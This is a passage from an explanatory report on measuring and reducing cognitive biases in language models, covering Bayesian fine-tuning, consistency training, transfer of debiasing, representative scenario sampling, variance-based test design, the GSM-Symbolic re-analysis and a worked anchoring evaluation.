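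The models trained by the Bayesian assistant also got better at recommending hotels and real products in an online store. The hotel test changes the subject but keeps the task almost the same, since the model still infers someone's tastes from a few choices. The online store is a harder test because the products have many more features and the researchers could not easily calculate the ideal answers. Neither test shows whether the models also got better at other uses of Bayes' rule, such as interpreting a medical test.

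In an October 2026 follow-up, *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked for the Bayesian method inside the trained models, focusing on Gemma 2 9B. The version trained with the Bayesian teacher made the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained with the all-knowing teacher. The researchers could also read estimates of the traveler's tastes more accurately from the first version's middle layers than from the second's. When they copied these estimates into the second version, its recommendations improved, but not to the level of the first.

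The model therefore seems to have learned to track and use the traveler's tastes, which could help with hotels too. But Tsvilodub and colleagues ran these tests on flights. To show that this mechanism contributes to transfer, researchers would need to find the same kind of estimates while the model recommends hotels, and show that changing them changes its recommendations.

### Training for consistency

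Developers could penalize a model whenever its answers contradict each other, instead of correcting one bias at a time. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes doing this with large numbers of artificial problems. The method needs no human labels, because a program can check the model's answers against one another.

For probabilities, the penalty is the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the model. In the earlier example of a 60% chance for an event and 50% for its opposite, someone who bets 50 cents each way is sure to make 5 cents, so the penalty is 0.05. For purchases, Andrews suggests a penalty of 1 minus the consistency index based on GARP. One batch of problems could cover grocery shopping, another a retirement portfolio and a third the use of time.

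Some research that Andrews reviews suggests that consistency can improve as a side effect of other training. In one 2025 study, reinforcement learning on the outcomes of real events made a model's forecasts contradict each other less, although consistency was not part of the reward.

Andrews's proposal would not remove content effects by itself, because it checks consistency only within each setting. A model could make consistent choices within groceries and within investments while taking very different risks in the two. Probability theory also does not require the same answer to a question about a disease and a question about a faulty machine part, even if the stated rates are identical. The disease and the fault are different events, so someone betting against the model could not guarantee a profit from the difference in its answers.

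To target content effects, developers would have to penalize a model for giving different answers to equivalent problems. That would work well for base-rate problems, where the stated rates determine the answer. It would be riskier for choices involving fairness or other people's expectations, because those choices can reasonably depend on the story. Developers would also still need to reward correct answers, since a model could give the same wrong answer to every version of a problem.

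### From professional problems to everyday ones

None of these studies directly tests whether robustness learned in professional scenarios carries over to everyday or abstract ones. Gao and colleagues used a financial task and an abstract one, but trained a separate model for each. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on economic problems and tested it on abstract games, but they measured skill at the games, not resistance to a bias.

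The closest evidence comes from two further tests by Wang and colleagues. Their model had learned to resist false majority claims in exam questions on law, mathematics and science. They then tried it on medical exam questions and on HellaSwag, a benchmark that asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. The table shows how much accuracy false claims cost, in percentage points, and roughly what share of all answers they turned from right to wrong:

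| Questions | False claim about | Accuracy lost, before and after training | Right answers spoiled, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam | the majority | 4.5, then 1.0 | 13%, then 7% |
| Medical exam | expert opinion | 33.0, then 26.0 | 41%, then 34% |
| Everyday scenes | the majority | 11.0, then 12.5 | 18%, then 15% |
| Everyday scenes | expert opinion | 53.5, then 42.0 | 60%, then 45% |

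False majority claims spoiled about half as many answers as before on the medical exam, but only about a fifth fewer in the everyday scenes. For false expert claims, the improvement was larger in the everyday scenes. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and question type, so these results don't establish that resistance carries over better from one exam to another than from exams to everyday life. The evidence is also only indirect, because exam questions about law and physics aren't the same as professional decisions.

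A proper experiment could adapt the test suggested earlier for comparing fields, a base-rate problem with an irrelevant number added. The professional version could be about a bank's fraud alarm, the everyday one about a phone's spam filter, and the abstract one about a device that sorts colored tokens. Researchers would train separate copies of one model to resist the irrelevant number:

1. One copy trains only on professional problems, one only on everyday problems and one only on abstract problems.
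2. Each of these copies has a control, which trains on the same problems without the irrelevant number. The control gets the same practice with the vocabulary and the calculations, but none in resisting a misleading detail.
3. Every copy then answers new problems in all three settings, with and without the irrelevant number.

Let $d_B$ be how far the irrelevant number moves the average answer in setting $B$. The share of the possible benefit that carries over from training in setting $A$ is

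$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{d_B(\text{control }A)-d_B(A)}{d_B(\text{control }B)-d_B(B)}$$

Suppose the number shifts answers to everyday questions by 17 points in both controls, by 14 after training on professional content, and by 5 after training on everyday content. Then $T = (17 - 14)/(17 - 5) = 3/12$, so a quarter of the benefit carried over. Without the controls, researchers might credit debiasing with an improvement that came from better arithmetic.

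Running the experiment in both directions is important because transfer may be stronger in one direction than the other. Training on professional problems might make a model reason carefully only when a problem contains words like "audit" or "diagnosis". Abstract problems lack such words, so a model trained on them might learn a more general method, or it might fail to recognize that the method applies to a real situation, a difficulty people had after a course in formal logic.

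Some test problems should also include an extra number that affects the answer, such as the result of a second, independent check. A model that had learned to ignore every extra number would do badly on these. They would therefore reveal the mistake that Wang and colleagues' model made after training only on false claims.

If little of the debiasing carries over, the next step would be to train on several professions while keeping the total number of examples the same. Varied examples helped people notice when a solution applied, and they might also help a model. If training on three professions helped more with everyday problems than training on one, developers might not need examples from every setting where they want a model to resist the bias.

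## How an evaluation should choose its scenarios

A bias found in a test of 20 scenarios matters beyond those 20 only if they represent a larger set, or population, such as all the loan applications a bank receives. A conclusion like "this model resists anchoring" is incomplete without a population, because whether it's true can depend on which population the tester means. When Basu and Chakraborty built criminal cases from real records, GPT-5.2 changed its verdict far more often than the models in their main test had on invented cases. ChatGPT wrote most of the stories in Dong and colleagues' portability experiment, so the results apply most directly to the kind of story ChatGPT writes.

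### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that researchers chose their participants carefully but generalized freely from whatever situations they had put in front of them. His alternative, representative design, samples situations from the environment in which people normally act. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes a demonstration from 1944 in which an experimenter followed a student through her daily routine for four weeks. The experimenter stopped her at random moments, in 180 situations altogether, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

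Brunswik also objected to experiments that use every combination of features equally often. In real bail hearings, for example, a defendant's age may be related to their ties to the community, so a judge who doesn't know about the ties can use age as a rough substitute. An experiment that pairs every age with every level of community ties equally often removes that relationship, and may include defendants no court would see.

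Even Brunswik's followers rarely met this standard. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of judgment in the Brunswikian tradition. Only 12 of the 32 that used real cases reported choosing them at random, and 33 of the 42 that used invented cases combined the features in every possible way. One obstacle is cost. Another is having to define the population, which Brunswik admitted he had not done precisely in the 1944 study.

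It is also unclear how often representative design changes the results. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared how people weigh information in representative and unrepresentative cases, and six reported a difference. The evidence of a difference is stronger in research on overconfidence.

### Trick questions and overconfidence

In a typical test of overconfidence, people choose between two answers to each question and state how sure they are, from 50% to 100%. They are overconfident if their average confidence is higher than the percentage they get right. Most early studies found substantial overconfidence, and warnings and rewards did little to reduce it.

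Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suspected that the questions were partly responsible. They gave 80 students in Konstanz 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study and also had them compare the populations of West German cities. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 with more than 100,000 inhabitants and used all 300 possible pairs.

| Questions | Correct | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
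|---|---|---|---|
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
| Randomly drawn cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |

Their explanation is that people rely on clues that usually work. At the time, a West German city with a team in the top soccer league was larger than a city without one in 91% of such pairs. Someone who used this clue and felt 91% sure would be right about its reliability. But if a tester picked surprising questions, so that half were exceptions to the clue, the same person would get 50% right and look overconfident by 41 percentage points.

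Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier. People usually look more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones. Griffin and Tversky found overconfidence on questions about US states that people answered correctly only about half the time, such as which state had the higher voting rate.

This link between difficulty and overconfidence is partly arithmetic, because both are calculated from the percentage correct. If people happen to do badly on a set of questions, the set looks harder and they look more overconfident. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) concluded from a mathematical analysis that all types of judges show this pattern in almost all cases.

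Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, compared 95 sets of results from selected questions with 35 from randomly sampled ones. Average confidence was 73% in both groups, but people answered 64% of the selected questions correctly and 72% of the random ones. Overconfidence was therefore about 9 points for selected questions and 1 point for random ones. Among only hard sets with the same accuracy (65%), it was 10 points for selected questions and 5 for random ones.

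Difficulty therefore explains some of the difference, but selection seems to matter too. The results came from separate studies that differed in other ways, so the size of selection's effect is uncertain. The remaining 5 points of overconfidence suggest that random sampling doesn't remove overconfidence from every subject. People may judge their knowledge well on familiar subjects, such as the cities of their own country, and badly on voting rates.

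The famous puzzles that researchers give to language models are also a selected set, because many of them became famous for misleading people. They can show that a model is capable of a particular mistake, but not how often it makes that mistake in ordinary use.

### When unusual scenarios are the better choice

Gigerenzer and colleagues themselves give a good reason to select difficult items. A wine lover who wants to find the limits of a friend's expertise will pick unusual bottles, because typical ones would be too easy. A random sample of short syllogisms would also be too easy for the strongest models. Mistakes in rare situations can do the most harm, and people who want to manipulate a model will look for the scenarios where it is weakest.

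Unusual scenarios can also distinguish between theories. Nobody encounters Cosmides's reversed cassava rule outside a laboratory, but unlike most ordinary rules about benefits, it distinguishes looking for cheats from following logic.

Selecting test items can also help compare models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, kept the items on which models' scores differed most. Differences between models then accounted for 16.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 4% to 19% on three public benchmarks. Such items are useful for ranking models but would give a poor estimate of a model's average performance.

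A test can serve both purposes if it records how common each kind of scenario is. Suppose 95% of a bank's loan files are routine and 5% are unusual, and a tester examines 50 of each. If the average bias is 0.02 in the routine files and 0.30 in the unusual ones, the plain average of 0.16 describes neither the bank's work nor its worst cases. Weighting each group by its share of the population gives

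$$0.95\times0.02+0.05\times0.30=0.034$$

The bank needs this figure to estimate the overall effect, and the 0.30 to decide which files a person should check.

### More answers or more scenarios

Even a random sample can be too small, and asking the same questions many times doesn't make it larger. Suppose a tester asks about $S$ scenarios $R$ times each and gives every answer a bias score. (If the score compares two versions of a scenario, each pair of answers counts as one.) The average bias differs from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and repeated answers to one scenario vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$. The variance of the overall average is then

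$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{SR}$$

Its square root is the standard error, which measures how far the average would typically be from the population's true average. With $\sigma_s=0.20$, $\sigma_e=0.40$ and 500 answers, the results are:

| Design | Scenario part | Answer part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 scenarios, 100 answers each | 0.04/5 = 0.008 | 0.16/500 = 0.00032 | 0.091 |
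| 100 scenarios, 5 answers each | 0.04/100 = 0.0004 | 0.16/500 = 0.00032 | 0.027 |

With five scenarios, even a million answers would leave a standard error of 0.089. Kraishan's study had the same limitation because it used five vignettes for each bias.

With five scenarios, an average bias of 0.10 is only about one standard error from zero. A tester who ignored the differences between scenarios would calculate a standard error of $\sqrt{0.00032}$, or 0.018, for both designs. The same bias would then look like overwhelming evidence, at more than five standard errors from zero.

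In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers were treating the words in an experiment as if they were the whole language, so a result could depend on a few odd words. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny extended the warning to other kinds of experimental material in 2012. Treating scenarios as random effects corrects the mistake by including the variation between them in the uncertainty of the result, as the formula does.

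Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, applied this idea to language models in December 2025. They asked 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses of a plastic bottle. Each model answered each of ten versions of the prompt 100 times. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, the choice of model 41%, and repetition 11%. For the number of ideas, prompt explained 4%, model 51% and repetition 34%. How a test should divide its runs between scenarios and repetitions therefore depends on what it measures.

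But their own confidence intervals have the problem they warn about. They calculated the interval for the effect of prompts on originality, 35.8% to 37.1%, by resampling the repeated answers while keeping the same ten prompts. Another ten prompts could easily give a very different share, and the interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

If writing a new scenario cost nothing, the most precise estimate of the average would come from asking about 500 scenarios once each, with a standard error of 0.020. But scenarios take work to write and check. If each one costs $c_s$ and each answer costs $c_a$, the best number of repetitions for a fixed budget is

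$$R=\frac{\sigma_e}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{\frac{c_s}{c_a}}$$

If a scenario costs 25 times as much as an answer, then with the standard deviations above, a tester should ask about each scenario ten times. The tester needs at least two answers per scenario to tell real differences between scenarios from noise.

### The re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic

In 2025 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published GSM-Symbolic, a test of whether language models can reason. They took 100 grade-school mathematics problems from a public benchmark, GSM8K, and made 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. The 25 models they tested were generally less accurate on the variants, and the researchers argued that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

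Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of those models. All are open-weight, have 2 to 27 billion parameters, and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 original problems, so their statistical model gave each problem its own level of difficulty. To measure uncertainty, they resampled whole problems with all their variants.

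Nineteen of the 20 models were less accurate on the variants, but the difference was statistically significant for only eight. After a correction for testing 20 models, it was significant only for phi-2, a small Microsoft model whose accuracy fell from 60% to 40%.

The variants also weren't fully equivalent to the originals, because they tended to contain larger numbers. Adjusting for this removed the significant difference in four of the eight models. Phi-2 still scored significantly lower on the variants, but larger numbers also reduced its accuracy. When it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, it solved 63% of the originals and 67% of the variants. It could evidently work out the steps, so its lower score on the variants when it did the arithmetic itself is poor evidence that it couldn't reason.

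These results undermine the broad claim about reasoning, but they don't show that rewording had no effect. The 20 models lost an average of about 5 percentage points, and 100 original problems are too few to reliably detect a loss that small in any one model. Even losses of about 7 points in two models weren't statistically significant. But the 19 losses aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly all the models would have done worse on the variants.

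### A test of anchoring from start to finish

The irrelevant file number suggested earlier for comparing fields can become the basis of a complete evaluation of anchoring.

The first step is to define the population the scenarios will be drawn from. Here it could be requests to estimate a probability from a short written file in medicine, banking, insurance, law, hiring, home repair, travel or gardening. A company with records of such requests could draw from them at random and remove private details. If no records are available, people who work in each field could list the estimates they often need, and the tester could draw from those lists.

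Each scenario then needs matched versions. In one, the file number ends in 15, and in another it ends in 85. If the average estimates are $\bar y_{15}$ and $\bar y_{85}$, the strength of the anchoring is

$$a=\frac{\bar y_{85}-\bar y_{15}}{85-15}$$

A model that ignores the number scores 0, and one that follows it completely scores 1. Estimates of 24% and 31% give a score of 0.10. A third version would have no file number. As in the previous section's design, some files would contain an extra number that does matter.

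Asking for a number also avoids having another language model grade the answers. Anand found that disagreement between language-model judges limits how reliable a test can be, however many items it has. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, 30 items and two judges were as reliable as 77 items and one judge. With one judge, adding items could never raise reliability to the usual standard of 0.80.

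Before testing any model, the tester should check that the versions are equivalent. The tester can state in the file that a computer assigns file numbers at random, so they carry no information. Several people who don't know the purpose of the test can then mark the facts they would use to make the estimate. If anyone marks the file number, the scenario needs rewriting. To compare fields fairly, the tester should also match the length of the files, the steps in the calculation and the size of the numbers, which GSM-Symbolic failed to match.

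The test could use 12 scenarios from each field, six familiar and six unfamiliar. In banking, a familiar scenario could involve an alarm for card fraud, and an unfamiliar one a detector for forged warehouse receipts. Half of each group would state all the rates the model needs. The other half would omit one rate, so that the model has to estimate it and an anchor can influence the answer more.

All 96 scenarios should be new, and the tester should keep them unpublished so that they don't end up in training data. A separate set would add file numbers as anchors to famous textbook problems, such as the medical test for a rare disease. If the anchors shift a model's answers to new problems but not to famous ones of similar difficulty, the model may have memorized the famous answers. The famous problems shouldn't count toward the main average, because they weren't drawn from the population.

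A small pilot can show how many answers the test needs. Suppose the anchoring score varies between scenarios in the same field with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between repetitions with one of 0.15. With five repetitions, the standard error for these eight fields is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{96}+\frac{0.15^2}{480}}\approx0.012$$

If the conclusion is meant to cover other fields, the eight fields are a sample too. A standard deviation of 0.05 between fields adds $0.05^2/8$ to the variance and raises the standard error to about 0.022. Adding more scenarios in the same eight fields would hardly reduce it. Each field still needs several scenarios, though, because in OptimismBench the individual scenario explained much more of the variance than the domain did.

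Now suppose a developer trains the model to resist anchors. The training should use examples from only five of the fields and leave the other three out entirely, so that they can test transfer to new subjects. The results might look like this:

| Fields | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Five used in training | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Three held out | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| All eight | 0.10 | 0.04 |

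Averaged over all eight fields, training appears to have removed more than half of the bias, but it removed only a fifth in the three held-out fields. Three fields are too few for a firm conclusion, so the developer should train more copies of the model with different fields held out.

The report should also give the spread of the anchoring scores, which is in the same units as the bias and so is easier to interpret than Dong and colleagues' total variation distance. Some of the observed spread is noise from the repeated answers, which the tester can subtract:

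$$\sigma_s^2\approx s^2-\frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the scenarios' average scores. If $s$ is 0.12, the formula gives $0.0144-0.0045=0.0099$, so the real spread is about 0.10. With an average of 0.08 and a bell-shaped distribution, roughly one scenario in nine would have a score above 0.20, so the average would be misleadingly low for a user with one of those problems.

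The report should list the worst field's score separately, but only after the tester has retested that field with new scenarios. With 12 scenarios per field, a field's average has a standard error of about 0.035. Even if the true score were 0.10 in all eight fields, the highest of the eight averages would typically be about 0.15, which is a form of the winner's curse.

An evaluation should also report accuracy, but separately from bias rather than combined with it as in the SemEval score. A model could lower its anchoring score to 0 by answering 50% to every question, and the problem would show only in its accuracy.
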